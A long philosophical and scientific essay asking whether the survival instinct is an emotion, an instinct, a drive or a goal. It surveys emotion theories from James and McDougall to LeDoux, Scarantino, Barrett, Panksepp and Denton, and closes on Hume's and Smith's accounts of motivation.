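# Is the survival instinct an emotion, or something any agent needs in order to go on existing?

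## What exactly is being asked?

The survival instinct, or self-preservation, is the tendency of a living thing to act in ways that keep it alive and unharmed. Nearly every organism shows some version of it, from bacteria that swim away from poisons to people who look both ways before crossing a road. Philosophers since the ancient Stoics have argued about where it comes from and whether a being could reason and act without it.

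In the everyday form of the argument, one person, say Ruth, claims that a perfectly rational being would not care whether it died, because wanting to live is only an emotion. Omar answers that such a being would not survive for long. A blog post, *What If AI Understood Death?* (2025), illustrates Ruth's claim with TARS, the robot from the film *Interstellar*. TARS can calculate the height of an approaching wave, the time to impact and the odds of survival, but lacks whatever would turn the calculation into urgent action. In people, according to the post, a built-in alarm prompts that action, and the alarm is "not logical - it's visceral".

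Ruth and Omar could both be right, even though they seem to disagree. Suppose the rational being does not care about dying and walks off a roof on its second day. This would fit both Ruth's prediction that it would be indifferent to death and Omar's prediction that it would walk off a roof. Ruth is answering the **classification question** of whether a survival instinct is an emotion, an instinct, a goal or something else. Omar is answering the **persistence question** of whether an agent without a survival drive would continue to exist.

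If Ruth presses him, Omar may add that a being that did not look after itself would not really be an agent. That is a new claim, and it belongs to the **action question** of whether a being must aim at its own preservation in order to act, or to keep acting. A being that was indifferent to its own survival and perished after an afternoon of brilliant work would show the danger of indifference, but it would still have acted.

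The answer to one of these questions does not settle the others. Wanting to live could be an emotion and still be indispensable, since natural selection may have kept animals alive by making them afraid. It could also be dispensable without being an emotion, if a being were sturdy enough to survive without it. Omar's prediction, even if correct, gives the indifferent being no reason to change, because that being does not mind ceasing to exist. Ruth needs the unstated premise that a rational being would have no emotions or that no emotion can be rational. By contrast, *Is the desire for life rational?* treats it as obvious that the desire to live is rational, and uses this as a premise in an argument against metaphysical naturalism, the view that the natural order is all there is.

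### The cliff, the dinner, the diagnosis and the policy

In ordinary talk, "survival instinct" covers pulling back from a cliff edge, eating because of hunger, dreading the result of a medical test and buying life insurance. Josephine Campbell (2025), in *Self-preservation (survival instinct)*, a popular encyclopedia entry, calls hunger an instinct, adds fear, and says that among thinking organisms self-preservation "may also be a strategy", with career networking as one example. Because the term covers both hunger and networking, it does not explain much about either.

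The step back from the edge is the best candidate for an **instinct**, an unlearned disposition, typical of the species, to behave in a certain way in certain conditions. The drop sets it off, and it looks much the same in anyone. She may also feel a lurch of fear, but that feeling is separate from the step. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux (2014) distinguishes the processes that produce conscious feelings of fear from the nonconscious processes that control defensive responses to threats, though he argues that the two interact. On that view, she may have stepped back before she felt afraid.

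Hunger is a **drive**, an internal state that pushes behaviour towards correcting a bodily need and fades when the need is met. It isn't tied to any particular movement. A hungry person can cook, order a pizza or take food from her neighbour's fridge, and any of these will satisfy it. She is seeking food rather than survival, and would eat the same dinner if she had never thought about starving.

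Her dread of the test result is an **emotion**, like anger. Theorists disagree about whether an emotion is a feeling, a judgement or a readiness to act, and her dread has something of each: the knot in her stomach, the thought that she may be ill, and her reluctance to pick up the phone. The term **feeling** is narrower and means only a conscious experience, in this case what the dread is like for her while she has it.

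Suppose for an hour on Wednesday she is absorbed in her work and feels nothing, though she still lets the clinic's call go unanswered. Is she afraid during that hour? LeDoux would keep the word "fear" for the conscious feeling, so on his usage she is not. In *Are LeDoux's survival circuits basic emotions under a different name?*, the philosopher Andrea Scarantino applies emotion words to motive states, which organise and prioritise behaviour towards an end whether or not the person feels them. On his usage she may well be afraid, though he and LeDoux could agree on every fact about her Wednesday.

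Buying the insurance is an **instrumental goal**, one she pursues because it helps her reach another goal, her children's security. That may be a **final goal**, one she pursues for its own sake. Life insurance doesn't help her stay alive, since it pays out only after she dies. By buying it, she has thought carefully about her own death and planned for her aims to be met without her. If she had given up smoking in order to see her children through school, staying alive would have been an instrumental goal. If she wants to go on living and has no further reason for it, staying alive is a final goal.

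Goals are easy to confuse with emotions, but a goal is what a person is trying to bring about, while an emotion is a state the person is in while trying. The forum post *What are Emotions?* lists survival, friendship, love and joy among our terminal values (another name for final goals) and concludes that emotions are a subset of terminal goals. Joy can be a goal, but dread is not one, and the woman would happily be rid of hers.

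The broader term **survival drive** means any built-in motive whose function is to keep its owner in existence, whether or not the owner feels it. Hunger counts, and so does whatever moved her feet at the cliff. A decision to give up smoking for the children's sake does not count, because she reasoned her way to it.

### What "instinct" commits anyone to

Scientists have never agreed on a definition of "instinct", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* (2009) shows. In the early twentieth century some authors credited human beings with two instincts and others with as many as 110. In 1908 the psychologist William McDougall defined an instinct as an inherited disposition to notice certain kinds of things, feel "an emotional excitement of a particular quality" on noticing one, and respond in a characteristic way, or at least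 feel the urge to. By this definition the survival instinct is partly an emotion, but only because McDougall made emotion part of what an instinct is.

Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen, who founded ethology (the biological study of animal behaviour) in the decades around the Second World War, thought instead that innate behaviour came in identifiable units, called fixed action patterns, which biologists could compare across species as anatomists compare bones. One example is the courtship of the three-spined stickleback, which Verplanck (1955) describes in *Since Learned Behavior Is Innate, and Vice Versa, What Now?* The male zigzags towards an egg-laden female, then swims for the entrance to his nest. If she doesn't follow, he turns back and repeats the routine until she does.

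For Lorenz and Tinbergen, an innate behaviour was constant in form and typical of the species. It developed even in animals that grew up alone, and it appeared fully formed in animals that had had no chance to practise. Their test was the deprivation experiment. For example, a songbird is raised from the egg without hearing its own species, and if it sings the species' song the following spring, the song is innate. Lorenz took an especially strict view in his early work, where, according to *The instinct concept of the early Konrad Lorenz*, he held that instinctive patterns are rigid and experience does not modify them.

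In 1953 the American psychologist Daniel Lehrman argued that deprivation experiments cannot show that a behaviour is innate. Such an experiment removes some features of the environment and leaves the rest in place. If the behaviour still appears, the experiment shows only that the animal did not need the features that were removed. Newly hatched chicks peck without lessons, which Lorenz attributed to innate forces. Lehrman pointed to research by the psychologist Zing-Yang Kuo, who had traced the peck back to movements the embryo makes before it hatches. Even a chick raised alone has spent weeks in an egg. Lehrman thought that calling the peck "innate" ends the investigation before anyone has found out how the behaviour develops.

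Some evidence went against him. In the 1920s Leonard Carmichael had kept salamander embryos under a drug that stopped them moving, and when he removed it they reportedly swam just like undrugged controls. Salamanders therefore don't seem to need practice to swim. But this too is a deprivation experiment, so it doesn't show what else in the embryo's surroundings the swimming depends on.

Tinbergen largely conceded the point, and by 1963 he considered it "heuristically harmful" to call behaviours innate. Lorenz conceded less. In 1965 he accepted that no trait is innate in itself, but he applied the distinction instead to the information that makes a trait fit its environment. A woman's palms develop calluses where the skin has rubbed, whereas an ostrich hatches with calluses already at its pressure points. Lorenz argued that the information for the ostrich's calluses therefore came from its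 ancestors through natural selection. Philosophers still debate the concept. In *Conceived This Way*, Northcott and Piccinini defend innateness, holding that a trait is innate to the degree that factors intrinsic to the organism at its origin cause it.

"Unlearned" claims less than "innate" does. *Innateness* gives the example of cuts and scratches, which nobody learns and nobody is born with. So we can call the woman's step back from the cliff an instinct and leave open how the disposition developed. Even "unlearned" is a factual claim that needs checking, and a long-standing complaint against instinct theorists is that they overlook early and subtle chances to learn. Calling her step an instinct also doesn't show that the disposition is rigid or that no upbringing could have prevented it, though people who say "it's just instinct" usually want to conclude one of these things.

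In the phrase "the survival instinct", the word "the" may do more harm than "instinct", because it suggests a single thing. The psychologist Knight Dunlap saw this problem in 1919. He accepted grouping activities by what they achieve, provided everyone understood the groups as a convenient way to classify them, but he objected when psychologists treated the groups as things in nature. One writer, for example, had posited an instinct of pugnacity and inferred from it that war would always be necessary. *The Attributes of Instinct* records a related objection from later critics of the ethologists, that it is a mistake to create a single category for behaviour that has varied physiological bases.

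Work on the brain supports them. In *Rethinking the Emotional Brain*, LeDoux (2012) says that mammals have at least five kinds of what he calls survival circuits, for defence, energy and nutrition, fluid balance, body temperature and reproduction. He doubts that even defence has a single circuit. In his scheme, aggression has no circuit of its own. Fighting off an attacker belongs to defence, fighting over mates to reproduction, and killing prey to feeding.

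Nothing on this list has "staying alive" as its target, and the items can conflict. Bright open spaces trigger defensive reactions in rodents, but the food may well be there. LeDoux argues that when one circuit is active, its responses take priority over other activities. Reproduction doesn't help the individual survive and sometimes kills it. So the phrase "a being without the survival instinct" is ambiguous in a way that matters to Omar's prediction, because the danger depends on which item is missing. A person who never felt thirst would be in trouble within days unless someone reminded her to drink, while a person with no fear of heights could live a long life on flat land.

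### Four ways of lasting

"Survive" is as loose a word as "instinct", and Omar's reply depends on it. The philosopher Richard Campbell (2008) divides the things that persist into energy wells and systems far from equilibrium in *A process-based model for an interactive ontology*. A rock is an energy well because its parts sit in a stable arrangement that takes outside energy to break up, such as a hammer blow or a hard frost. It survives until something supplies enough of that energy. Rocks do nothing to preserve themselves, yet some are older than any animal, so Omar's claim is false in its most sweeping form, that anything which does not look after itself soon stops existing.

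A clock keeps going only if its owner has a motive to wind it, oil it and replace the worn parts. An indifferent being could last in the same way for as long as other people found it useful or were fond of it. Omar would then have to explain why those motives would run out.

Unlike a rock, a bacterium is far from equilibrium, and on Campbell's account such systems can persist only by interacting with their environments. A bacterium falls apart if it goes without food for long enough. It prevents this by moving away from harmful chemicals and taking in nutritious ones. This is **self-maintenance**, activity by which a system keeps up the conditions of its own existence, as opposed to merely lasting. A candle flame does a little of this, since its heat melts the wax that feeds it, but it cannot search for more fuel when the wax runs out, whereas a bacterium can swim up a glucose gradient.

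A bacterium must maintain itself to go on existing, which is a stricter need than any that a rock or a clock has. It needs a working mechanism to do this, but so far the explanation involves no feeling or goal. Edge's *The Adjacent Possible* defines an autonomous agent without mentioning either, as something that can reproduce itself and do at least one thermodynamic work cycle. The bacterium with its spinning flagellum meets that definition.

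Finally, a being may protect itself because it has worked out that it cannot do what it wants if it is destroyed. (Whether almost any goal would supply such a reason is a separate question.) This requires a goal that the being's death would frustrate, a true belief about the danger, and some means of avoiding it. Protection of this kind lasts only as long as the reason for it. If the woman wanted to stay alive solely to pay for her children's schooling, a large enough life insurance policy would remove her reason for keeping away from cliffs, though she would presumably still step back from the edge instinctively.

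Human beings last in all of these ways at once. Bone is durable, and surgeons repair it when it breaks. The body keeps its temperature and blood sugar within the range it needs to continue, which is called **homeostasis**, even in people who have no opinion about whether they want to live. People also last by planning. If Ruth's rational being lacked only the wish to go on living, everything else could still work. How long it survived, which Omar said was "not for long", would depend on how much of everything else it had and how dangerous its surroundings were.

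## Is the survival instinct an emotion?

The American psychologist William James gave instinct and emotion separate chapters in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), but admitted that he could not keep them apart. He accepted the usual definition of instinct, on which an animal acts without foreseeing the end its action serves. A hare, for example, runs from a dog without any thought of living longer. James held that whatever sets off an instinct also sets off an emotion, and that the two differ mainly in how far the reaction goes. The emotional reaction usually stays within the animal's body, as a pounding heart or held breath, while the instinctive reaction goes on to deal with its cause, by running from it or hitting it. A frightened man who stops himself from running is still pale. Some things, such as jokes, excite an emotion but no instinct, because they don't call for any practical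 action.

James is better known for his account of what the emotion is. He held that the feeling comes after the bodily reaction. When the woman at the cliff edge sees the drop, her body changes directly, through mechanisms she was born with, and her feeling of those changes is the fear. On the common-sense view, she feels afraid first and steps back because of it. In his main argument, James asks the reader to imagine a strong fear and then take away the quick heartbeat, the shallow breathing, the trembling lips and the weak limbs. He found that only a cold judgement about the situation remained. Without the bodily changes, he wrote, we might see a bear and "judge it best to run", but we would not feel afraid. Someone in that state would be very like Ruth's rational being, and James leaves open whether the judgement alone would make them run.

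McDougall, in *An Introduction to Social Psychology* (1908), tied instinct and emotion more closely together by giving each of the main instincts its own emotion: fear for flight, anger for pugnacity, disgust for repulsion and wonder for curiosity. For McDougall, the emotion is what the instinct feels like while it is working, not just something that tends to occur with it. He thought experience could change what triggers an instinct and what the animal does in response, but hardly changes the feeling itself. On this view, a man who has learned to fear his bank manager and crosses the road to avoid him feels the same fear that once made his ancestors flee up trees.

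McDougall's pairing of instincts with emotions explains some odd cases well. He described children of four or five who show every sign of fear when a friend playfully roars at them, even while they sit on his lap with their arms round his neck. They seem to know that there is no danger, but the roar still triggers the instinct. The pairing works less well for pugnacity, which he conceded did not strictly meet his own definition of an instinct because no particular kind of object sets it off. A hungry dog, for example, gets angry at anything that comes between it and its bone. Joy and sorrow have no instinct of their own, so he had to deny that they were emotions in the strict sense. He also thought that the feelings of the simpler instincts were too indistinct to have names, but hunger, if it is one of them, has a distinct feeling and a name. The paired instincts and emotions also don't always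 help an animal survive. Terror can cause convulsions or even death, and McDougall remarked that an animal with too much curiosity was likely to die early.

Both men assumed that an instinct such as flight brings a feeling with it. James even held that we feel every bodily change, "acutely or obscurely", the moment it occurs. Much of the later argument is about whether that is true.

### From the smell of a fox to a frozen rat

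LeDoux became known for his research on how the brain responds to threats, and many readers credited him with finding the source of fear in the amygdala, a small structure deep in each side of the brain. In 2012 he proposed describing the same research with as little mention of emotion as possible. He wrote instead about survival circuits, each of which detects a particular kind of problem or opportunity and organises the animal's response to it. His most detailed example was defence.

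Certain chemicals in a fox's odour are enough to make a laboratory rat freeze, whether or not it recognises the fox. A harmless sound can have the same effect if a shock has followed it before. The signal from the sound goes to the lateral part of the amygdala, then to its central part, and then to the periaqueductal grey, a midbrain region whose outputs to the motor system hold the rat still. Damage to one part of the periaqueductal grey disrupts the freezing.

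While the rat stands still, outputs from its amygdala cause neurons to release noradrenaline, dopamine and other chemicals across the brain, and cause the adrenal glands to release adrenaline and cortisol into the blood. These substances make the brain more responsive to the threat that triggered them, so the response sustains itself while the threat is present. The rat stops eating, drinking and mating. It pays attention to whatever is relevant to the danger and forms memories of it. It may also learn a new response if one is available, even when the only reward is that the warning sound stops. LeDoux calls this a global organismic state. It can't last indefinitely, because the rat gets hungrier until the risk of starving outweighs the risk of going out for food.

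LeDoux proposes that people feel fear when the cortical networks that support consciousness represent this state, match it with memories of similar occasions and label it. English has more than thirty words for shades of fear, and he thinks the words help to divide up the experience. A rat has no words and lacks some of the relevant cortex. He concludes that similar behaviour is poor evidence of similar feeling when brains differ in the parts that support consciousness, but he does not conclude that rats feel nothing.

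LeDoux refuses to call the circuits emotions because their function is to manage behaviour. They influence feelings indirectly, by supplying some of the ingredients. The circuits also match emotion words poorly. The standard lists of basic emotions don't include fluid balance, and his list of circuits doesn't include one for joy. Nor does fear correspond to a single circuit. Scarantino reports LeDoux's example that fear of a bear involves the defence circuit and fear of freezing to death involves the temperature circuit, while fear that a certain politician will win an election need not involve any of the circuits.

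LeDoux also points to bacteria, which retreat from harmful chemicals even though they have no neurons. In *The Deep History of Ourselves* (2019), he traced the ability to detect and respond to danger back to the first cells, almost four billion years ago. Nervous systems came some three billion years later, and he thinks the brain machinery for feeling fear came later still. If he is right, protective behaviour alone isn't enough to show that an organism feels anything.

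The argument supports that conclusion, but it doesn't show that feeling plays no part in how a rat or a person avoids danger now. A dog needs its lungs even though animals lived without lungs for a very long time. The neurologist Antonio Damasio interpreted a similar case differently. In *Looking for Spinoza* (2003), he saw the essence of emotion in a single-celled paramecium swimming away from danger, though he did not attribute feeling to it.

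### The trouble with the word "fear"

LeDoux thinks most people hear "fear" as the name of a conscious experience. The phrase "fear circuit" therefore carries a surplus meaning, because readers credit the circuit with a feeling it may not produce. Majeed, in *The New LeDoux*, divides this complaint into four claims: readers took the research on threat circuits to be about felt fear; they were wrong, because different circuits produce the feeling; phrases like "fear system" misled them; and scientists can prevent the confusion by reserving "fear" for the feeling.

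The argument depends mainly on the claim about different circuits, and Majeed lists five findings that LeDoux offers for it. The most persuasive ones show that bodily defences and feelings of fear can each occur without the other. Threats that people do not consciously perceive can still activate the amygdala and set off bodily defences without any feeling of fear, and patients with damage to the amygdala can lack those defences and still feel afraid. Feelings of fear also generally match poorly with measurements of behaviour and bodily response. LeDoux adds that drugs developed by watching animals' defensive behaviour are more likely to change what patients do than what they feel, though some researchers have criticised his argument. The fifth finding, that no single circuit below the cortex produces the feeling of fear, nearly restates the conclusion.

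These findings leave some room for doubt. Evidence about what people feel comes largely from what they say, and James could have answered that a feeling may be too obscure to report. The patients can feel fear without a working amygdala, but they still have the rest of the lower brain. Jaak Panksepp, a neuroscientist who studied emotion in animals, held that a system running from the amygdala through the hypothalamus to the periaqueductal grey produces both the feeling of fear and the behaviour. Electrical stimulation along this system makes animals flee, and some human patients have reported terror when surgeons stimulated the periaqueductal grey. LeDoux can reply that the stimulation also affects the cortex.

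Majeed rightly points out that the argument does not depend on LeDoux's own theory of consciousness, only on the claim that circuits centred on the amygdala do not constitute the feeling. But Panksepp denied this claim, so it is less neutral than it may sound.

Majeed's warning about inference is useful even to someone undecided about the brain. In a 2002 survey by Luc Faucher and Christine Tappolet, Majeed finds the argument that the amygdala is responsible for fear and steers attention, so fear steers attention. This works if "fear" means the threat circuit throughout, but fails if the meaning shifts from the circuit to the conscious feeling. Ruth could make the same mistake by reasoning that the machinery that keeps us out of danger is fear, that fear is a feeling, and that a purely rational being, having no feelings, would therefore lack the machinery. But the machinery that keeps us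 out of danger may be different from the feeling we call fear.

### Fear that nobody feels

Scarantino agrees with LeDoux that different circuits produce the defensive behaviour and the feeling, but rejects his advice about terminology. He would call the defensive mechanism "basic fear" and the experience a "feeling of fear". Ordinary speech supports him up to a point. "Tom shot the bear because he was afraid" uses fear to explain what Tom did, whatever he felt. But Scarantino denies that common sense should settle scientific vocabulary. He supposes that astronomers confused many people when they removed Pluto from the list of planets, and he sees no reason for them to put it back.

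Scarantino says "basic" fear because he has given up on fear in general as a scientific category. Psychologists found that "memory" covered several systems and now study short-term and long-term memory separately. He wants to study basic fear in the same way, without claiming that it covers everything people call fear. He also departs from the psychologist Paul Ekman, whose list of basic emotions (anger, fear, happiness, sadness, disgust and surprise) is the best known. Ekman held that each emotion triggers a fixed sequence of facial expressions, bodily changes and actions. Researchers looked for these bodily signatures for decades, and Scarantino concludes that the search has failed. He replaces the fixed sequence with an impulse that takes priority over other activities but leaves the details of the response open.

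Scarantino has written a paper on whether survival circuits are basic emotions under a different name, and his answer is roughly that they nearly are. He uses "basic fear" for the mechanism that LeDoux calls the defence circuit, and they largely agree about how it works. But LeDoux thinks a theory of emotion should explain how feelings come about, while Scarantino thinks it should explain how emotions motivate behaviour. Scarantino's approach lets a scientist attribute basic fear to a baby or a rat without first settling what either of them feels. But it isn't obvious why hunger wouldn't then count as a basic emotion, since it also organises behaviour and takes priority over other activities.

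If Ruth adopts Scarantino's vocabulary, she can call the defensive part of the survival instinct an emotion, but she can't then conclude that a being without feelings would lack it.

The psychologist Michael Fanselow (2018) treats fear as a single emotion that includes defensive behaviour, the bodily changes that support it and the conscious experience of danger. He argues that the experience also affects behaviour, since it can fill consciousness so completely that the animal does only what evolution has prepared it to do. His disagreement with LeDoux is therefore about more than terminology. If Fanselow is right, an animal that had the circuits without the feeling should behave differently under attack, perhaps more flexibly, whereas LeDoux's account gives no obvious reason to expect a difference.

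### Twenty-four milliseconds

LeDoux and Scarantino both start from evolved mechanisms for particular jobs, such as defence. Barrett and Finlay (2018), in *Concepts, goals and the control of survival-related behaviors*, question whether a fixed, dedicated circuit ever produces a defensive behaviour. Their best example is the larval zebrafish, which has almost no experience. When something looms at it, it can flip away in under 24 milliseconds, much like a reflex, with the help of the Mauthner neurons, large cells in its brainstem. If it has another 50 milliseconds, these neurons become progressively less involved and its escapes become less predictable. With up to 200 milliseconds, it can take account of places to hide, and the computation extends throughout the brain. Less predictable escapes are useful because predators can exploit predictable ones. The tentacled snake, for example, twitches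 its body on one side of a fish so that the fish flips towards its mouth.

Barrett and Finlay argue that defensive behaviour is less rigid than it looks in laboratories. A rat alone in a bare box, facing a noise or a shock it can't control, has few options and so shows the same few responses. They also draw on research into movement. An animal can run from one place to another by many paths, using many combinations of joints and muscles, and its nervous system assembles the movement to suit the slope, the footing and the animal's fatigue. If defensive actions are like other purposeful actions, many groups of neurons can produce the same escape.

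A lot depends on that "if". The larva's fastest escape relies on identifiable cells, so the example supports both specialised hardware for emergencies and flexibility when there is time. LeDoux already doubted that defence has a single circuit and accepted that learning can adjust the responses. Barrett and Finlay call their proposals friendly amendments, which seems fair with respect to behaviour.

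In Lisa Feldman Barrett's theory, the brain constantly uses similar past occasions to predict what the body will need and what it is about to sense. An emotion occurs when the brain makes sense of all this with an emotion concept, and survival circuits supply only one of the ingredients. In *Survival circuits*, a note to her book *How Emotions Are Made* (2017), Barrett accepts that people have circuits for fighting, fleeing, feeding and mating, but says they "are not dedicated to emotion". The book gives the example of an aching stomach, which the brain may experience as hunger in one setting and as anxiety in a doctor's office. On this account, a woman waiting for a test result could have the same ache as someone waiting for lunch but be in a different state, because her brain has categorised it differently.

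*Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025) contrasts this with the theory of the neuroscientist Edmund Rolls, who defines an emotion as a state, produced by a reward or punishment, that gives the animal its goals for action. The paper objects that Barrett emphasizes sensing the body more than the evidence about James's theory supports. For example, people with spinal injuries may lose much of the feeling from their bodies and still report emotions.

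### Hunger, thirst, pain and air

Daily survival depends little on fear, though fear gets most of the attention in this dispute. A person in a safe town may go for weeks without needing to escape anything, but she still needs water every day and air every few seconds. Leaving reproduction aside, LeDoux lists four circuits that keep the individual alive, and three of them regulate food, fluid and temperature. If the survival instinct includes these, whether it is an emotion depends largely on whether states such as hunger are emotions.

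Psychologists traditionally said no, because they saw fear as a reaction to something outside the animal and hunger as a drive from within. That line isn't very clean, since LeDoux cites experiments in which a sound that used to accompany food makes rats eat when they are already full. A better distinction is whether reasons should change the feeling. The woman's fear of a snake ought to fade when she finds that it is rubber, and we might call it unreasonable if it stayed. But someone who still feels hungry while fasting before an operation isn't making a mistake. When Ruth says that wanting to live is only an emotion, she seems to mean that reason could correct it or do without it, which fits fear better than thirst.

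Panksepp sorted affects, his term for good and bad feelings, into three classes. Sensory affects are the pleasantness or unpleasantness of sensations such as a sweet taste or a burn. Homeostatic affects, such as hunger and thirst, reflect the state of the body. Emotional affects, such as fear and rage, come from the brain's own systems for action. In this scheme, hunger is an ancient feeling that we share with other mammals, but it isn't an emotion. It does activate one of Panksepp's seven emotional systems, SEEKING, which sends a hungry animal out to look for food and also drives it to explore after it has eaten.

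Antonio Damasio draws a similar boundary, counting hunger and thirst as drives and fear and anger as emotions, though he treats both as programmes of action that keep the body in balance. He reserves the word "feeling" for the mental experience of what the body is doing. In a 2022 article, he and Hanna Damasio called states such as hunger, thirst, pain and well-being "homeostatic feelings" and proposed that these were the first conscious states to evolve. If they are right, animals felt needs such as hunger before they felt fear. LeDoux would probably disagree, because he ties conscious feelings to the cortex, while Damasio, as Majeed notes, has shifted his emphasis from the cortex to the brainstem.

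The Australian physiologist Derek Denton would call all of these states emotions. His "primordial emotions" include thirst, hunger, pain, the need for air and the need for sleep. Each consists of a sensation that is hard to ignore and a compelling intention to do something about it. Denton regarded them as the subjective part of the instincts that regulate the body's chemistry. McDougall had said something similar about fear and flight.

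Denton and his colleagues used brain scans to study thirst. They infused salty water into volunteers' veins to make them very thirsty, then let them drink as much as they wanted. Activity in parts of the cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the brain, rose with the thirst. Both the activity and the thirst fell within minutes of drinking, well before the water could have corrected the salt in the volunteers' blood.

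The urge to breathe is an even clearer case of a feeling that responds to a stand-in for the real danger. It depends mostly on the build-up of carbon dioxide and much less on the shortage of oxygen. Someone holding her breath soon finds it unbearable, but a pilot in thin air keeps breathing out carbon dioxide and can pass out without ever feeling short of breath. The urge is therefore a poor guide to whether a person is getting enough oxygen, let alone whether she will survive. It is also very hard to reason away and very unlike a considered preference for staying alive.

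The International Association for the Study of Pain defines pain as an "unpleasant sensory and emotional experience". The sensory part can occur without the emotional part, since some patients on morphine say that the pain is still there but no longer bothers them.

### Where the theories really disagree

Scientists still disagree about how to define emotion, where to draw its boundaries and whether conscious experience is central to it, according to Adolphs, Mlodinow and Barrett. The table compares how the main theories would classify fear, hunger, a bacterium's retreat from poison and a calculated decision to see a doctor. Some entries apply a theorist's definition to a case the theorist did not discuss.

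| Theory | Fear | Hunger | Bacterium's retreat | Decision to see a doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| James | Yes: the feeling of bodily changes | Doubtful: she feels her body, but need not have perceived anything exciting | No | No: a judgement |
| McDougall | Yes: the felt side of flight | Doubtful: perhaps too simple an instinct | No | No, though he thought instincts lay behind all action |
| LeDoux | Yes, if "fear" means the conscious feeling | Not the circuit's activity; possibly the conscious feeling | No | No |
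| Scarantino | Yes, felt or not | Not on the usual list, but hard to exclude | No | No, though basic fear may prompt it |
| Barrett and Finlay | Yes, when the brain applies that concept | Not usually: the brain applies a different concept | No | No, unless the brain makes sense of it as worry |
| Panksepp | Yes: an emotional affect | No: a homeostatic affect | No | No |
| The Damasios | Yes: a programme of action, which may also be felt | No: a drive, with its own feeling | Not a felt one, though Antonio Damasio saw the essence of emotion in a similar case | No |
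| Denton | Yes, though not a primordial one | Yes: a primordial emotion | No | No |

All of these theories count fear as an emotion in some sense, and none counts the decision to see a doctor as one, even if dread prompted it. Damasio counts the bacterium's behavior as an emotion only with qualifications, if at all. So whichever theory Ruth prefers, she is right about only part of what people call the survival instinct.

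We can tell whether a disagreement is about words by asking whether the two sides expect different things to happen. Denton and Panksepp agree that hunger is felt, ancient and powerful, and calling it an emotion changes none of their predictions. LeDoux and Scarantino disagree about the word "fear" in much the same way, although their usage reflects different views of what a theory of emotion is for.

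Barrett and Finlay's doubt about dedicated circuits is a factual matter, and researchers can make progress on it by recording from animals as they escape in realistic surroundings. Fanselow's claim that the feeling changes the behaviour is also factual, but it is harder to test because nobody knows how to remove the feeling and leave everything else in place.

The hardest factual dispute, between LeDoux and Panksepp, is over whether the brain regions below the cortex produce feelings by themselves. Rats that lose their cortex soon after birth still grow up to play with one another. Panksepp took this as evidence that they still feel. LeDoux could take the same finding as evidence that play doesn't require feeling. Rats can't report what they feel, so the finding doesn't settle the dispute.

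## Can reason alone supply a wish to go on living?

None of these theories counts a calculated decision to see a doctor as an emotion. It is tempting to conclude that calculation could keep a person alive all by itself, if she were good enough at it. The Scottish philosopher David Hume denied this in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He thought that reasoning never moves people to do anything unless they already care about something. His argument runs roughly like this:

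1. Reason does two jobs. It works out abstract relations, as in mathematics, and it learns from experience what causes what.
2. Abstract reasoning affects our actions only by helping us judge causes and effects. A merchant adds up his accounts to find out what sum will pay a debt.
3. Knowing that one thing causes another moves us only if we care about the cause or the effect.
4. Discovering the connection does not make us care about either.
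5. So reason alone never starts an action.

Suppose a doctor tells the woman from the cliff that she will die within a year unless she has an operation. Learning this fact about cause and effect will lead her to have it if she wants to live, or wants something that her death would prevent, but it will give her practically no motivation if she doesn't care about anything the operation would change.

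Hume went on to argue that reason cannot hold a passion back either. Only a contrary impulse can stop an impulse, and he had just argued that reason has none of its own. In this context he wrote that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". He also thought that a passion cannot contradict the truth, because it does not represent anything. Thirst is no more true or false than being five feet tall. We can call a passion unreasonable if it rests on a false belief, like fear of a rubber snake, or if it leads us to choose means that won't work, but he thought the mistake even then is in the judgement. It follows that someone who prefers their own ruin to a stranger's slight discomfort has not made an error of reasoning.

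Hume agrees with Ruth that a being with nothing but reason would not care whether it died, but that being would not care about anything else either. It wouldn't do sums or answer Ruth's questions, because those are actions too. His argument therefore gives her no reason to think that a rational being would drop the wish to live in particular.

Rationalists mostly attack the first premise. They hold that reason can also discover that something is good, or that there is reason to do it, and that this discovery can move a person to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions philosophers who think a judgement of what is good can lead to action independently of any earlier desire. Hume leaves this out of his list of what reason does, so his argument gives a reader who believes reason can do it little reason to change her mind.

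Another weak point, which is easier to repair, is that Hume traces aversion and desire to the prospect of pain or pleasure in the *Treatise*. This seems too narrow. Merivale (2014), in *An Enquiry Concerning the Passions*, argues that Hume later gave up this hedonism about motivation while still opposing the rationalists. The argument doesn't depend on hedonism, since it only requires that our caring comes from somewhere other than reason.

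### The love of life

Hume thought that some passions are so calm that we know them by their effects more than by how they feel. Reasoning doesn't usually stir us up either, so we mistake these passions for reason. He included among them "certain instincts originally implanted in our natures", such as benevolence, resentment, kindness to children and the love of life. This would explain why many people would say that they look after themselves calmly and sensibly, with no passion involved.

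Hume, then, treats the love of life as both an instinct and a passion, and most of the time it involves hardly any feeling. His word "passion" covers desires as well as what we now call emotions, so he did not have to choose between instinct and emotion. In modern terms, he is describing an unlearned motive that people seldom notice in themselves.

He also warned against confusing a calm passion with a weak one. When a passion becomes the settled principle of someone's conduct, everything else has already given way to it, so it causes no agitation. The same good also produces a violent passion when it is near and a calm one when it is remote, so the woman's concern for her life could appear as terror at the cliff edge and as a mild inclination to buy a smoke alarm on the way home.

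This is awkward for Ruth, because a being that lacks only the violent passions will still buy the smoke alarm. To make it indifferent to death, she must also take away the calm passions, which she has probably been counting as part of its reason. But Hume's explanation is suspiciously hard to test. When someone quietly takes good care of herself, he credits a calm passion and a rationalist credits reason. Her behaviour would be the same either way, so Hume's case has to rest on the numbered argument.

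### Wanting without feeling

*The Humean Theory of Motivation* (Michael Smith, 1987) gives the best-known modern version of Hume's view. It relies on a difference between beliefs and desires that philosophers call direction of fit. Beliefs are supposed to fit the world, whereas desires move us to make the world fit them. If a man believes there is milk in the fridge and then sees that there isn't, he should give up the belief. If he wants there to be milk in the fridge, he can keep the desire when he sees there is none, and go to the shop to buy some. Smith argues that anyone moved by a reason has a goal, that having a goal means being in a state that the world must fit, and that being in such a state is desiring.

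Holton (2009) explains in the lecture notes *Belief/Desire Psychology & The Humean Theory of Motivation* that, for Smith, a desire is a set of dispositions to act in certain ways given certain beliefs. Hunger may need its characteristic feeling, but Smith does not require desires in general to feel like anything.

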